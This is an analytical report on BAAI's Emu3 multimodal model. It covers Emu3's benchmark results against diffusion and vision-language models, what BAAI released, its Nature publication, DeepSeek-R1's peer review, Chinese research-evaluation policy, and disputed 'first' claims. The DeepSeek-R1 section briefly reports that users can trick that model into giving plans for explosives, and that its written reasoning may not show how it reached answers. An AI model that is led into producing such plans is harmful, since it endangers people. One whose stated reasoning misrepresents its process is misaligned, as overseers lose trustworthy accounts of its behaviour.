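BAAI released the two copies as Emu3-Gen and Emu3-Chat. According to the *Emu3* documentation in Hugging Face's Transformers library, a widely used collection of AI software, users need to load the right one for each task. The scores that follow therefore come from separately tuned versions of one pretrained model. This weakens the idea of a single system that does everything, though less than it might seem, because Emu3-Gen and Emu3-Chat, unlike LLaVA and Stable Diffusion, share a design and initial training.

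Emu3 also uses a technique from diffusion research to generate pictures. At each step, the sample code in BAAI's repository for *Emu3* runs the model twice, once with the user's prompt and once with a list of faults such as "blurry" and "bad anatomy". It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions to steer the picture towards the prompt and away from the faults. Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation.

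### Pictures: Emu3 against SDXL

BAAI mainly compared Emu3's image generation with that of SDXL, the flagship of the Stable Diffusion family, released in July 2023. Human judges scored Emu3 higher than SDXL overall on English prompts, and about level with two closed systems, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2. The test used 100 prompts and three judges, which is enough to detect a large difference between two models but not a small one.

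Emu3's results on the automatic tests are more mixed. GenEval uses short prompts, such as two named objects or an object of a given colour, and software checks whether the picture contains what the prompt describes. T2I-CompBench checks whether the right colour, shape or texture goes with the right object. DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts, and a separate model answers questions about the picture. BAAI also ran Emu3 on GenEval and T2I-CompBench with prompts that GPT-4V had expanded. Higher scores are better.

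| Test | SDXL | Emu3, original prompts | Emu3, expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 0.637 | 0.611 | 0.791 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 0.541 | 0.473 | 0.585 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.742 |
| DPG-Bench, overall | 74.65 | 80.60 | not reported |

With the original prompts, Emu3 was marginally behind SDXL on GenEval and ahead on only one of the three parts of T2I-CompBench. The preprint's claim that Emu3 beat SDXL on these tests depends on using GPT-4V to expand Emu3's prompts, which was not done for SDXL. BAAI had a sensible reason for expanding them, since Emu3 had learned from long, detailed captions and a five-word prompt was unlike anything in its training. OpenAI had tested DALL-E 3 in the same way. But some of the gain may come from GPT-4V doing part of the task. The largest improvement was in placing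 objects correctly relative to each other, where the score rose from 0.17 to 0.49, and a rewritten prompt can spell out a layout that the image model would otherwise have to infer.

DPG-Bench is better evidence for Emu3, because both models got the same long prompts and Emu3 scored six points higher. Newer diffusion models did better still, with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scoring 84.08 and Playground v3 scoring 87.04 on DPG-Bench, and the full Stable Diffusion 3 scoring 0.74 on GenEval.

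A second commenter on Hugging Face pointed out that Emu3 has 8 billion parameters and SDXL has 3.5 billion, and that FLUX, a strong diffusion model from the summer of 2024, would have been harder to beat. The comparison with SDXL does favor Emu3, although SDXL only generates images, while Emu3 also uses its parameters for language and video.

Tuning on human preferences slightly lowered most of the automatic scores. GenEval with expanded prompts, for example, fell from 0.66 to 0.64, while DPG-Bench rose by a point. BAAI attributes the drops to its judges caring about overall beauty, which these tests don't measure. That is plausible, and the judges did rate the tuned version higher.

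### Questions about pictures: Emu3 against LLaVA-1.6

BAAI compared Emu3 with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 on image understanding. In the preprint, Emu3 averaged 62.1 across twelve public tests and LLaVA-1.6 averaged 61.7. The tests cover everyday photographs, diagrams, charts, text in images and university-level exam questions, among other things.

A gap of 0.4 points is effectively a tie. LLaVA-1.6 was ahead on eight of the twelve tests, and its biggest win was on MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, with 67.4 against 58.5. Emu3 made up the difference mainly on two reading tests. It scored 68.7 against 53.2 on OCRBench, which tests recognition of text in images, and 68.6 against 54.8 on ChartQA, which asks about charts. Without those two tests, LLaVA-1.6 would lead by about 2.5 points.

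Emu3's strength in reading is a little surprising because its tokenizer discards so much detail, but the charts, tables and documents in its training data probably help to explain it. BAAI could have chosen a more flattering set of tests. The table includes three more, on science questions, scanned documents and infographics, and Emu3 won all of them. Counting them would have increased its lead to about two points. For two of the three, however, Emu3 was trained on images from the related training sets and LLaVA-1.6 was not.

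Emu3-Chat's tie with LLaVA-1.6 was a good experimental result, though it gave users little reason to switch. BAAI's comparison also left out the strongest open models of September 2024, such as Qwen2-VL and Pixtral. LLaVA's developers started with a trained language model and with CLIP, an image encoder already trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Emu3 kept up without either. It was clearly ahead of other models without a separate image encoder, scoring 58.5 on MMBench against 52.3 for EVE, an earlier model of that kind from some of the same researchers.

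### Video: Open-Sora, Kling and Gen-3

BAAI tested Emu3's videos on VBench, which scores clips on 16 qualities, from smooth motion to whether the right objects appear, and combines them into a total out of 100. The preprint compares Emu3 with 13 other models, all diffusion models. Emu3 scored 80.96, while Open-Sora 1.2, the open model BAAI chose as its main comparison, scored 79.76.

Accounts of Emu3's standing against the best commercial systems conflict. Zhidx, a Chinese technology news site, reported in February 2026 that Emu3 had beaten Kling, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, and Gen-3, from the American company Runway. But a post about *Emu3* on Alibaba Cloud's developer site, from October 2024, says that it fell short of both. The preprint's own table settles the matter for the 2024 model:

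| Model | VBench total |
|---|---|
| Gen-3 | 82.32 |
| Kling (July 2024) | 81.85 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.61 |
| T2V-Turbo | 81.01 |
| Emu3 | 80.96 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 79.76 |

The post is right and Zhidx is wrong. BAAI also wrote in the text of the preprint that Emu3 falls short of Kling and Gen-3. At the time, BAAI claimed less than Zhidx later did on its behalf. BAAI's repository lists only open models among those Emu3 beat, and Science and Technology Daily reported an advantage over "other open-source models". Even that was too broad for video, since two open models, CogVideoX-5B and T2V-Turbo, scored higher. A later table in *Nature* could contain new scores, but it would not change what the 2024 model achieved.

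The differences are small in any case. Emu3 beat Open-Sora 1.2 by 1.2 points and lost to Gen-3 by 1.4, so the two results deserve similar weight. The table gives separate scores for 11 of the 16 qualities, and Emu3 beat both Kling and Gen-3 on two of them, background steadiness and amount of movement. Its lead over Kling on background steadiness was less than a tenth of a point. For movement, it scored 79, the highest of all 14 models, compared with 60 for Gen-3 and 47 for Kling. Some video models score well for smoothness by barely moving anything, but Emu3 did not do that. However, it scored 78 for showing the human action that the prompt asked for, the lowest of the 14.

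According to the preprint's appendix, BAAI also ran Emu3's videos through two more networks before scoring them, one to steady the picture and one to enlarge it fourfold. The team built the first from the part of Stable Video Diffusion that compresses and restores video, not the part that performs the diffusion. Commercial systems may well refine their output too, but Emu3's score of 80.96 includes the effect of two networks that don't work by next-token prediction, and the preprint gives no score without them. Emu3 led Open-Sora 1.2 by only 1.2 points, so these networks could account for its lead.

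The video result is still the most novel of the three. Before Emu3, there was little evidence that a plain next-token model could generate video of this quality. Emu3 showed that one could by scoring in the middle of a group of diffusion models. No score in the 2024 preprint shows that next-token prediction is a better method for video than diffusion.

### What BAAI released

BAAI published Emu3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, one of the most permissive in common use. Anyone may run the model, change it, and sell products built on it, provided they keep the licence and copyright notices. The licence also covers any patents the contributors hold on what they released.

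In September 2024, BAAI released the tokenizer, Emu3-Gen and Emu3-Chat, along with code to run them. In October it added Emu3-Stage1, the model after the first stage of training, and scripts for tuning it further. The Emu3-Chat files total 34 gigabytes, and the Alibaba Cloud post describes running the model on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is expensive hardware that many university laboratories have. The tokenizer may have been the most useful part for other researchers, because BAAI said that no robust tokenizer for both images and video had been publicly available before.

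A copy of the Emu3 project page from April 2025, in ecosyste.ms' *Next-Token Prediction is All You Need*, still lists the evaluation code and the scripts for the main training and preference tuning as unreleased. The training data is not on the list of releases either. Another laboratory could therefore run and adapt Emu3, but to repeat the experiment from scratch it would have had to assemble its own data and write much of its own code.

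The gap is widest for video. The released image model has a context window of 9,216 tokens, enough for one 720-by-720-pixel picture and a caption. A five-second clip needs more than 13 times that many tokens. The four models on the project's page did not include the version that made the videos or the two networks that refined them, so in April 2025 an outsider could test Emu3's pictures and its answers to questions but could not check its VBench score.

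## From preprint to Nature, and what the main journal certifies

The Emu3 team posted its preprint on 27 September 2024, and BAAI formally launched the model on 21 October. *Nature* published the paper on 28 January 2026, 16 months after the preprint. By then, BAAI had already replaced the model with Emu3.5, released in 2025.

The 16 months between preprint and publication don't measure how long peer review took, because a team can post a preprint well before submitting to a journal, and revisions can involve months of new experiments. For comparison, the paper on DeepSeek's R1, a language model for mathematics and coding, went from preprint to *Nature* in about eight months.

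### What changed after the preprint

Huang's interview and the press coverage describe the main differences between the preprint and the article, though not the details of every table.

The most visible change is the title. The preprint's title, "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", makes a strong claim. Most AI researchers would also recognise it as a joke on "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer. The *Nature* title, which begins "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction", only describes the subject.

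The claims about performance seem to have softened too. According to the abstract of *Emu3*, the model "outperforms several well-established task-specific models". The introduction to the interview that Geopolitechs translated calls the published results "comparable" to those of specialised models, and the interviewer described the video results similarly. The weaker claim fits the 2024 scores better, since Emu3 effectively tied with LLaVA-1.6 on questions about pictures and ranked mid-table for video. Reviewers often ask for such changes, but the authors may have made this one on their own. Huang still spoke of "flagship-level performance" in the interview.

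The Nature article also covers uses of the model that the preprint's main text does not. Geopolitechs mentions robot control and interactive content in several media, and Jin describes Emu3 adding a written description to each scene it generates, as in a picture-story book. Producing text and pictures together would be a real addition, because in 2024 users had to load one copy of the model to generate pictures and another to answer questions.

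### The robot test

Huang told the interviewer that the team had turned Emu3 into a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The team tested it on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Huang said it did as well as models designed for robotics, but gave no figures.

The closest public figures are for UniVLA, a robot model that Wang, Li and colleagues built on Emu3 and described in the June 2025 preprint *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model*. Xinlong Wang, who led the Emu3 project, co-wrote it. The scores below are UniVLA's and may differ from those in the *Nature* article.

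CALVIN has four simulated environments and 34 kinds of task, such as opening a drawer. People recorded the training examples by steering the simulated robot remotely. In the test, the model gets five instructions in a row, and its score is the average number it completes before failing.

UniVLA uses the same transformer as Emu3 and starts from the weights of Emu3's first training stage, before any training on video. Emu3's tokenizer converts the camera images into codes. For movements, the team used an existing method that describes a short stretch of motion as a mixture of frequencies, much as JPEG does with a picture, and converts the result into codes from a list of 1,024. These codes replaced the last 1,024 entries in the text vocabulary. Each training example is a single sequence of tokens that starts with the instruction and then alternates between images and movements.

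The team first trained the model on 622,000 robot videos to predict the frames that follow from an instruction and an opening image. This step required no record of the robot's movements. The team then trained the model on CALVIN's examples, counting only the errors on movement tokens.

UniVLA completed at least one task in 98.5 per cent of the sequences and all five in 85.1 per cent. Adding up the rates for one to five tasks gives the average:

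$$0.985 + 0.961 + 0.931 + 0.899 + 0.851 \approx 4.63 \text{ tasks}.$$

The best earlier model in the comparison, RoboVLMs, averaged 4.49. In a harder version of the test, the models trained in three of the four environments and were tested in the fourth. UniVLA averaged 4.41 there, against 4.28 for the next best model.

Wang and colleagues also tried other kinds of training for the first step, keeping the second step the same:

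| First step | CALVIN average, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.46 |
| Predicting movements | 0.52 |
| Generating pictures from text | 3.79 |
| Predicting video without instructions | 3.59 |
| Predicting video from instructions | 4.61 |

Without the first step, a model with Emu3's weights completed fewer than two tasks on average, so most of UniVLA's score depends on the extra training rather than on an existing ability to control robots. But the scores do support BAAI's broader idea that learning to predict images is useful for more than making them. When the team skipped the first step but had the model predict images as well as movements during the second, it still averaged 4.42.

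That variant may be closer to the one in *Nature*. Huang contrasted the Emu3 version with approaches that need additional video training, which is how UniVLA got its best score. A score of about 4.4 would also fit Huang's modest description, since it would put Emu3 roughly level with the best robot models of early 2025.

Scores on CALVIN are now close to the maximum, and diffusion models have caught up. *Unified Diffusion VLA* (2025), which uses diffusion over tokens to generate images and movements together, reports 4.64 on the same version of the test where UniVLA scored 4.63, a negligible difference. *MMaDA-VLA* (2026), another diffusion model, reached 4.78, probably on the harder version, since the best rival in its comparison scored only 4.44. The robot test is good evidence that Emu3's method transfers to a new kind of data, but it doesn't show that robots need next-token prediction.

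### The main journal and its editors

Chinese researchers call the publisher's other "Nature" titles "child journals" (子刊). They differ from the main journal mostly in how they select papers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* selects work that matters to people in AI, and *Nature Communications* publishes solid advances from every field of science. *Scientific Reports*, from the same publisher, requires only that a paper be technically sound. Authors can transfer a paper that *Nature* rejects to one of these journals, which helps explain why the main journal has a higher standing.

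According to the publisher's *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, a paper must be robust and original, have "outstanding scientific importance" and reach a conclusion that interests readers from many disciplines. Only robustness is mainly about whether the work is correct. The publishing-advice company Manusights, summarising *Nature*'s guidance in October 2026, puts acceptance at about 8 per cent and notes that the editors decline most submissions without sending them to reviewers. *Nature* doesn't regard that first decision as a judgement of whether the work is technically valid.

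Nature's editors are full-time staff. *Research intelligence*, an older Times Higher Education profile of the journal, describes 25 professional editors who made all the decisions, with no board of practising scientists. The editors also make the final decision after peer review. NeuWrite West's *Nature's Editors on Paper Selection* quotes an editorial listing their criteria for it, including depth of insight into mechanisms, value as a data resource and the usefulness of "an innovative technique". Emu3 offers little insight into why next-token prediction works on images, but it could plausibly qualify as a technique.

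Publication in *Nature* means that a few specialists found the work sound enough after revision, and that a professional editor thought scientists in other fields would want to know about it.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a test of peer review

*Nature* published the DeepSeek-R1 paper on 17 September 2025 and put it on the cover. R1 works through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek trained it largely by trial and error, rewarding it for correct final answers instead of giving it worked solutions to imitate. The paper is a useful guide to what peer review can do for a large model because its authors and some of its reviewers have discussed it publicly.

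According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news story, DeepSeek responded to the reviewers by toning down language that made the model sound human and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and how safe the model was. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek disclosed the cost of training R1 for the first time. It was $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

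The published article by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, is much more candid about the model's risks and weaknesses than a typical product announcement. In a statement on ethics and safety, they warn that users can trick the model into producing, for example, plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability could make such plans more workable. They rate the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also report that it mixes languages, overthinks easy questions, can't use a calculator or search engine, and does worse when the user supplies worked examples.

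Some human-sounding language remained after peer review. The article still describes an "aha moment", when an intermediate version of the model interrupted its own working to start again, and it celebrates "the power and beauty" of the training method. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the reviewers, was still unhappy about this after publication. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, in Science News, reports his view that people read too much into such text. The training rewarded every token that led to a correct answer, including detours and dead ends, so the written "thoughts" need not show how the model reached the answer.

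Kambhampati also pointed out that a fixed set of test problems can't show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it from the internet. To address this, DeepSeek had added results on fresh problems, which make memorisation a less likely explanation but don't reveal what happens inside the model.

The reviewers also had to consider a suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model had probably absorbed some AI-generated text from the web. The reviewers could not check this directly because the company released only samples of its data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another reviewer, told *Nature*'s reporter that he couldn't be completely sure. He found the denial credible mainly because of evidence from outside the review, since other laboratories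 had got good results using DeepSeek's published recipe.

Peer review did not end the argument over R1 either. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on the publisher's own community site, asks what standards should apply when large models appear as "scientific achievements". Its author also wrote a critical review of the R1 study's methods, ethical governance and scientific claims.

*Nature*'s editors clearly wanted more papers of this kind. The day after the R1 paper came out, the journal ran an editorial titled *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), which argued that peer review is good for AI models. BAAI's Emu3 paper appeared four months later, in a journal that was openly inviting large-model research, though this doesn't mean that *Nature* lowered its standards for it.

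### What reviewers could check in Emu3

A reviewer could have checked a good deal of Emu3 without training a new model. They could have run the released image and question-answering models to see whether the scores held up, asked why the team had expanded Emu3's short prompts but not SDXL's, and requested the video score without the two networks that cleaned up the clips. They could also reasonably have asked for comparisons with stronger models from 2024.

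Repeating the training is a different matter. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With 8.5 billion parameters and the rough figure of two trillion image tokens estimated from the Emu3.5 paper, that comes to

$$6 \times (8.5 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{23} \text{ operations}.$$

An Nvidia A100, a processor that many universities own, manages perhaps 120 trillion operations a second in this kind of work. The job would take one A100 about 230,000 hours, or 64 of them about five months, not counting text and video. Reviewers are unpaid and usually have a few weeks. They would also have needed BAAI's unreleased training data. So they have to trust BAAI's account of the training and look for signs that something is wrong.

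Reviewers also can't establish whether a result will last. They can say that a method is new and that it works at the size tested, but it takes years to learn whether it keeps working in much larger models or whether other laboratories adopt it. The 16-month delay provided a little of this evidence, because by January 2026 UniVLA and Emu3.5 had already extended the method. But both came from BAAI and its collaborators, so they are weaker evidence than independent adoption would be.

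### The editors' comment and Huang's reasons

According to Jin's report in the Chinese press, *Nature*'s editors said that Emu3 was of great significance for building scalable, unified multimodal AI systems. Jin gives the comment only in Chinese and doesn't name an editor.

The editors' comment is favourable but fairly general. It concerns the direction of research and does not describe Emu3 as better than other models or the first of its kind from China. It explains why the editors chose the paper, but it shouldn't count as a second endorsement, since they would naturally consider a paper they had accepted important.

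The interviewer asked Huang why BAAI had sent engineering work to a journal known for basic science. Huang replied that he hoped "to correct the biases of traditional natural science". He said natural scientists look for the laws behind things that already exist, whereas an AI system has to be built before anyone can study it. He cited the Wright brothers, who flew before aerodynamics was a mature science. If researchers had to wait for a complete theory, he said, they might not build AI even in 300 years.

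Huang was partly answering Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who by Huang's account had said that DeepSeek's model showed no new scientific progress. Huang considered this the wrong test for a technology. He has a point, as engineers have often built useful things that nobody could fully explain. But the Wright brothers are an awkward example, because they did a lot of careful science even without a complete theory. When their early gliders produced less lift than the published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and measured some 200 wing shapes. The equivalent for Emu3 would be experiments that isolate which parts of the design matter, like those in the UniVLA paper.

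Huang also defends engineering better than he explains the choice of *Nature*. AI conferences routinely accept engineering work that has no theory behind it. *Nature* had also been publishing systems of this kind for years, including DeepMind's Atari-playing program in 2015 and AlphaGo in 2016, so its editors were already more open to such work than he implied. A more plausible reason is that *Nature* reaches the scientists he wanted to persuade, whereas a conference paper would mostly have reached people who already agreed with him. The journal's prestige was probably an attraction too.

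### Conferences, journals and counting papers in China

Researchers in most sciences publish their best work in journals, but AI researchers mostly send theirs to annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which publish full, peer-reviewed papers. The conferences have fixed deadlines and usually give a decision within three to five months, after at most one round of replies to reviewers. Journal review can involve several rounds of revision and has no fixed end date. Conferences are also where other AI researchers and employers look for new work. The Transformer appeared at NeurIPS in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020.

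The UniVLA team took this usual route and published at ICLR (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), so Xinlong Wang's collaborators used a conference for the robot model and *Nature* for the model it is built on. Other researchers skip formal publication. Wang Jian, president of Zhejiang Lab, told the Global Times that many important papers no longer appear in traditional authoritative journals (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025). He identified DeepSeek as the turning point for this more open way of sharing research. DeepSeek's most famous paper, on R1, later appeared in *Nature*, but the model had already changed the field by then.

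Outside AI, *Nature* still carries great weight in China. Universities there group it with *Cell* and *Science* as "CNS" and count their papers in the three journals. Wuhan University Library's *2024年国内学者 CNS发文报道（三）* (2024) lists 67 papers from May and June 2024 with a Chinese institution listed first, 40 of them in *Nature*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had 14 of the 67, Tsinghua nine and Peking University eight. Because *Nature* also prints news and opinion, the library counts only research articles and reviews. It credits each paper to one lead institution. A *Nature* paper is an honour for a Chinese institution, but by this count the country produced about 20 a month in that period.

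The same respect for journals shows in the annual list of top Chinese advances chosen by members of the country's two national academies. In the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Top 10 News for S&T Advances of China for the Year 2025* (2026), four of the ten entries cite papers in *Nature*. DeepSeek-R1 is second, but its entry takes a figure from the peer-reviewed paper out of context, giving 294,000 dollars as the "total training cost" and omitting the 6 million for the base model. Publication isn't essential to making the list, since the first entry, a record run by a fusion reactor, cites no paper.

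The Chinese government has been trying since 2018 to make research evaluation less dependent on papers. That July, the Communist Party and the State Council ordered changes to the evaluation of projects, researchers and institutions. In October, the science ministry and four other bodies began a campaign against the "four onlys" (四唯), meaning judgement by papers, job titles, degrees or awards alone. The education ministry added a fifth, official talent titles. The aim was to stop universities and funders from just counting publications, which had encouraged researchers to write many weak papers and had led some universities to pay large cash bonuses for publishing.

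The science ministry issued more detailed rules in February 2020. It told evaluators to judge basic research by a few representative works, generally no more than five papers, with at least a third from Chinese journals. It also told them not to use papers as the main measure of applied research and technology development, and it banned using national research-programme money to reward publication. In a parallel document, the education and science ministries told universities to stop paying bonuses based directly on papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of international journals.

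These rules discourage counting papers much more than they discourage rewarding prestige. The science ministry's list of high-quality papers includes those in leading international journals, and *Nature* is the obvious example. If a researcher can submit only five papers, one in *Nature* may become more valuable. Wuhan's library was still publishing its tally four years after the new rules, although that doesn't show that anyone's promotion depends on the tally.

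Emu3 fits the 2020 rules a little awkwardly. Huang describes large models as technological innovation, and under those rules evaluators should judge such work mainly by what it can do. The ministry's list of high-quality papers also includes those presented at top conferences, so a paper at NeurIPS or ICLR could have served BAAI well enough in a formal evaluation, and probably sooner. But it would have been much less likely to earn an article in *Guangming Daily*.

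## Whether it was the first, and the first of what

At least five versions of the claim that Emu3 marked a first appeared in the first half of 2026. They differ on who was first and at what, so an earlier paper can disprove one without disproving the others.

### Five versions

Jin's sentence in *Guangming Daily* was about an original large-model result, led by one of the country's research institutions, in *Nature*'s main journal. It was probably not the earliest version. In *国产AI大模型密集上新 22股获融资客大手笔买入*, a *Securities Times* report on AI shares from early February, Liang Qiangang (梁谦刚, 2026) used almost the same sentence and attributed it to *Science and Technology Daily*. The wording is so close that the newspapers may all have worked from BAAI's own publicity.

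Liang's sentence leaves out the word "original", which strictly speaking makes it the bolder claim, because it also covers models that Chinese institutions had adapted from someone else's.

Zhidx, counting differently, called BAAI the second Chinese large-model research team to publish in *Nature*, after DeepSeek, and the Emu3 paper the first from China on multimodal models to appear in the journal. Both claims cover Chinese teams at any kind of organisation.

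In June, Dong also ranked Emu3 second after DeepSeek, and added that it was the first such result that a research institution in China had "independently completed" (独立完成). The phrase is Dong's, but it comes just before a quotation from Wang Zhongyuan and may well have come from BAAI's press briefing. "Independently completed" is stricter than "led by", because it would be false if even one other institution had been a partner.

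The introduction to Geopolitechs' translated interview omits "large model" from the claim and describes the paper as the first by a Chinese research institute in the journal's main edition. This is wrong. By Wuhan University Library's count, Chinese institutions led 40 *Nature* papers in May and June 2024 alone. Peking University had three other papers in *Nature* in the same two days as Emu3, including one on a flexible AI chip. The mistake is probably careless condensing, since the same sentence begins with "large-model" teams, but it gives English readers a much grander claim than the Chinese newspapers made.

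### Removing one term at a time

Taking the terms out of Jin's version one by one shows which of them the claim needs. Besides DeepSeek-R1, three earlier models are useful for this:

- Centaur predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, led the work and published it in *Nature* in July 2025. The team built it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta.
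- BriVL matches pictures with text. Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing trained it on 650 million image-text pairs, as part of BAAI's WuDao project, and published it in *Nature Communications* in 2022.
- Aurora forecasts weather, air pollution and ocean waves. Microsoft led the work, which Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for the Earth system*, published in *Nature*. National Taiwan University is among the authors' institutions, which matters if "our country" includes Taiwan.

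| Term removed | Earlier work that then disproves the claim | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | Many of the 40 Chinese-led papers in *Nature* from May–June 2024 | Clear |
| Research institution | DeepSeek-R1, September 2025 | Clear |
| Our country's | Centaur, July 2025 | Good, unless "original" excludes a model built on Llama |
| Main journal | BriVL, 2022 | Good, if universities count as research institutions |
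| Led by | Aurora, May 2025 | Weak, since it depends on counting both Taiwan and universities |
| Original | None known | – |

The claim clearly needs "large model" and "research institution", which are also its two vaguest terms. "Original" makes no known difference to the result.

A harder test is to look for an earlier paper that might meet all the terms at once. The two best-known candidates are both about weather forecasting. *Nature* published both online on 5 July 2023 and printed them one after the other.

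### Pangu-Weather and the word "large"

Pangu-Weather comes from Huawei Cloud, part of the Chinese company Huawei. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that starts from the state of the atmosphere at one moment, given as 69 quantities, such as wind and temperature at various heights, for each of about a million points on the globe. Four networks predict the same quantities 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours later, respectively, and the system chains them to look further ahead. For a 56-hour forecast, it runs the 24-hour network twice, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice.

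In tests on past weather, Pangu-Weather was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on every quantity compared, and it was more than 10,000 times faster. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was limited because they trained and tested the model on reanalysis data, a cleaned-up record of past weather, whereas a working forecaster has to start from live observations.

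The Pangu-Weather paper lists Huawei Cloud as the address for all six authors, so it can't disprove a claim about research institutions. It could contradict the versions from Zhidx and Dong, which put Emu3 second behind DeepSeek. If Pangu-Weather counts as a large model, DeepSeek was not the first Chinese team to publish one in *Nature*, and Emu3 was third at best.

Chinese writers readily called Huawei's Pangu-Weather a large model in 2023. Zhang Yang (张阳, 2023) used the term 大模型 (large model) in *《Nature》杂志正式刊发华为云盘古气象大模型研究成果*, a report for Huanqiu, and specified that the paper was in the main Nature journal. Huanqiu later carried Jin's article.

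The label also had some academic support. China's National Natural Science Foundation named AI weather forecasting one of the country's top ten scientific advances of 2023, and Xinhua's *China's top 10 science advances in 2023 released* (2024) singled out Huawei's model. *人工智能大模型为精准天气预报带来新突破* (2024), a commentary on that choice by Zhang Feng, Huang Xiaomeng and colleagues in *Chinese Science Bulletin*, has "large AI models" in its title.

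The system is small by parameter count, however. Its four networks have about 64 million parameters each, for a total of about 256 million. That is fewer than the largest version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. It is also about one thirty-third of Emu3's total, and DeepSeek-R1 is larger still, with 671 billion parameters.

In computing power, Pangu-Weather is much closer to Emu3. Training each network took about 16 days on 192 Nvidia V100 processors, so the four together needed

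$$4 \times 16 \times 24 \times 192 \approx 295{,}000 \text{ processor-hours}.$$

By the peak speeds that Bi and colleagues quote, an A100 is 2.6 times as fast as a V100, so Pangu-Weather's training was equivalent to roughly 113,000 hours on A100s. The rough estimate for Emu3's training on images was 230,000 hours on the same chip. Pangu-Weather took perhaps half as much computing as that part of Emu3's training, even though it has so few parameters.

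The better reason to exclude Pangu-Weather is that it only forecasts weather, and its forecasts don't include rain. It can't answer questions or draw pictures. Bi and colleagues do compare it with large pretrained language and image models, but to suggest what such models might do for weather.

A weather model can count as a 大模型. The title of the Aurora paper in *Nature* includes "foundation model", the nearest English equivalent. But Aurora fits the term better than Pangu-Weather does, because it has 1.3 billion parameters and its developers adapted one pretrained network to several forecasting jobs.

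Zhidx and Dong can therefore defend "second" if they mean general-purpose models. They use the term more strictly than much of the Chinese press did in 2023.

### NowcastNet and the words "research institution"

NowcastNet is a more serious problem for BAAI's claim because a university led the work. *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists three institutions: Tsinghua University's School of Software, the China Meteorological Administration and the University of California, Berkeley.

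NowcastNet predicts heavy rain up to three hours ahead. It takes nine radar maps, made ten minutes apart, and produces the maps that should follow. Its first network uses a simple law of how rain moves:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial t} + (v \cdot \nabla)\,x = s.$$

Here *x* is the rainfall at each place, *v* is the speed and direction of the rain's movement, and *s* is the rate at which it grows or fades. The network estimates *v* and *s* from the past maps and then shifts the rain accordingly, which gives the broad pattern down to about 20 kilometres. A second network adds detail at a scale of one to two kilometres. A third is trained to distinguish real radar maps from generated ones, and training the second network against it makes the second network's output more realistic.

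In a blind comparison with the leading methods of the time, 62 Chinese meteorologists ranked NowcastNet's forecasts first in 71 per cent of cases.

It may not count as a large model, however. Its main networks are U-Nets, which typically have tens of millions of parameters. It is also even more specialised than Pangu-Weather, because the movement of rain is built into its structure.

Zhang, Long and colleagues do call it "a foundational model for skilful precipitation nowcasting", meaning that a forecaster can train it on plentiful radar data from one country and then adapt it to a country with less. They trained it on American data from 2016 to 2020 and adapted it with about a year and a half of Chinese data. But the task stayed the same, and "foundation model" usually means a model that people can adapt to many different tasks.

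OneScience's *NowcastNet_Earth*, which describes a reproduction of the model on Hugging Face, calls it a "large model" by a Tsinghua team, published in the "main edition" of *Nature*. If that is right, and universities are research institutions, Jin's claim is false. But OneScience had no part in the original work, so its wording is only evidence of how loosely people use the term "large model".

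The *Chinese Science Bulletin* commentary is better evidence. In it, Zhang Feng, Huang Xiaomeng and colleagues survey Chinese AI weather and ocean models, including NowcastNet, and list Fudan, Tsinghua and other universities among the "research institutions" (研究机构, a near-synonym of Jin's 科研机构) working on such models. They work at Fudan and Tsinghua themselves, and wrote in 2024, when nobody had a reason to choose words with the Emu3 claim in mind.

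NowcastNet is a counterexample to Jin's claim, but only if "large model" includes specialised weather models and "research institution" includes universities.

The role of China's weather service complicates the question. Bi Xinyuan and Dai Kan (2025), in *人工智能在气象预报中的突破性进展与科学价值*, describe NowcastNet as a joint development by Tsinghua and the National Meteorological Center, where Dai works. The centre isn't a university, so a paper it had led would be harder to exclude. But Tsinghua's School of Software comes first in the paper's list of institutions, and the last author, Wang Jianmin, is a professor there. The weather service was a partner and supplied the Chinese radar data.

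Plenty of careful writers count universities as research institutions, but few people would count NowcastNet, a rain-forecasting U-Net, as a large model alongside ChatGPT. NowcastNet is therefore a fairly weak counterexample to Jin's claim.

NowcastNet does not contradict Dong's version on any reading, because three institutions shared that work and none completed it independently. NowcastNet, Pangu-Weather and DeepSeek-R1 do not contradict Zhidx's statement about multimodal models either, because they work only with radar maps, atmospheric data and text respectively. If Zhidx's statement is true, it is more informative than Jin's, since it covers companies and universities as well as institutes.

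### Biology, medicine and Hong Kong

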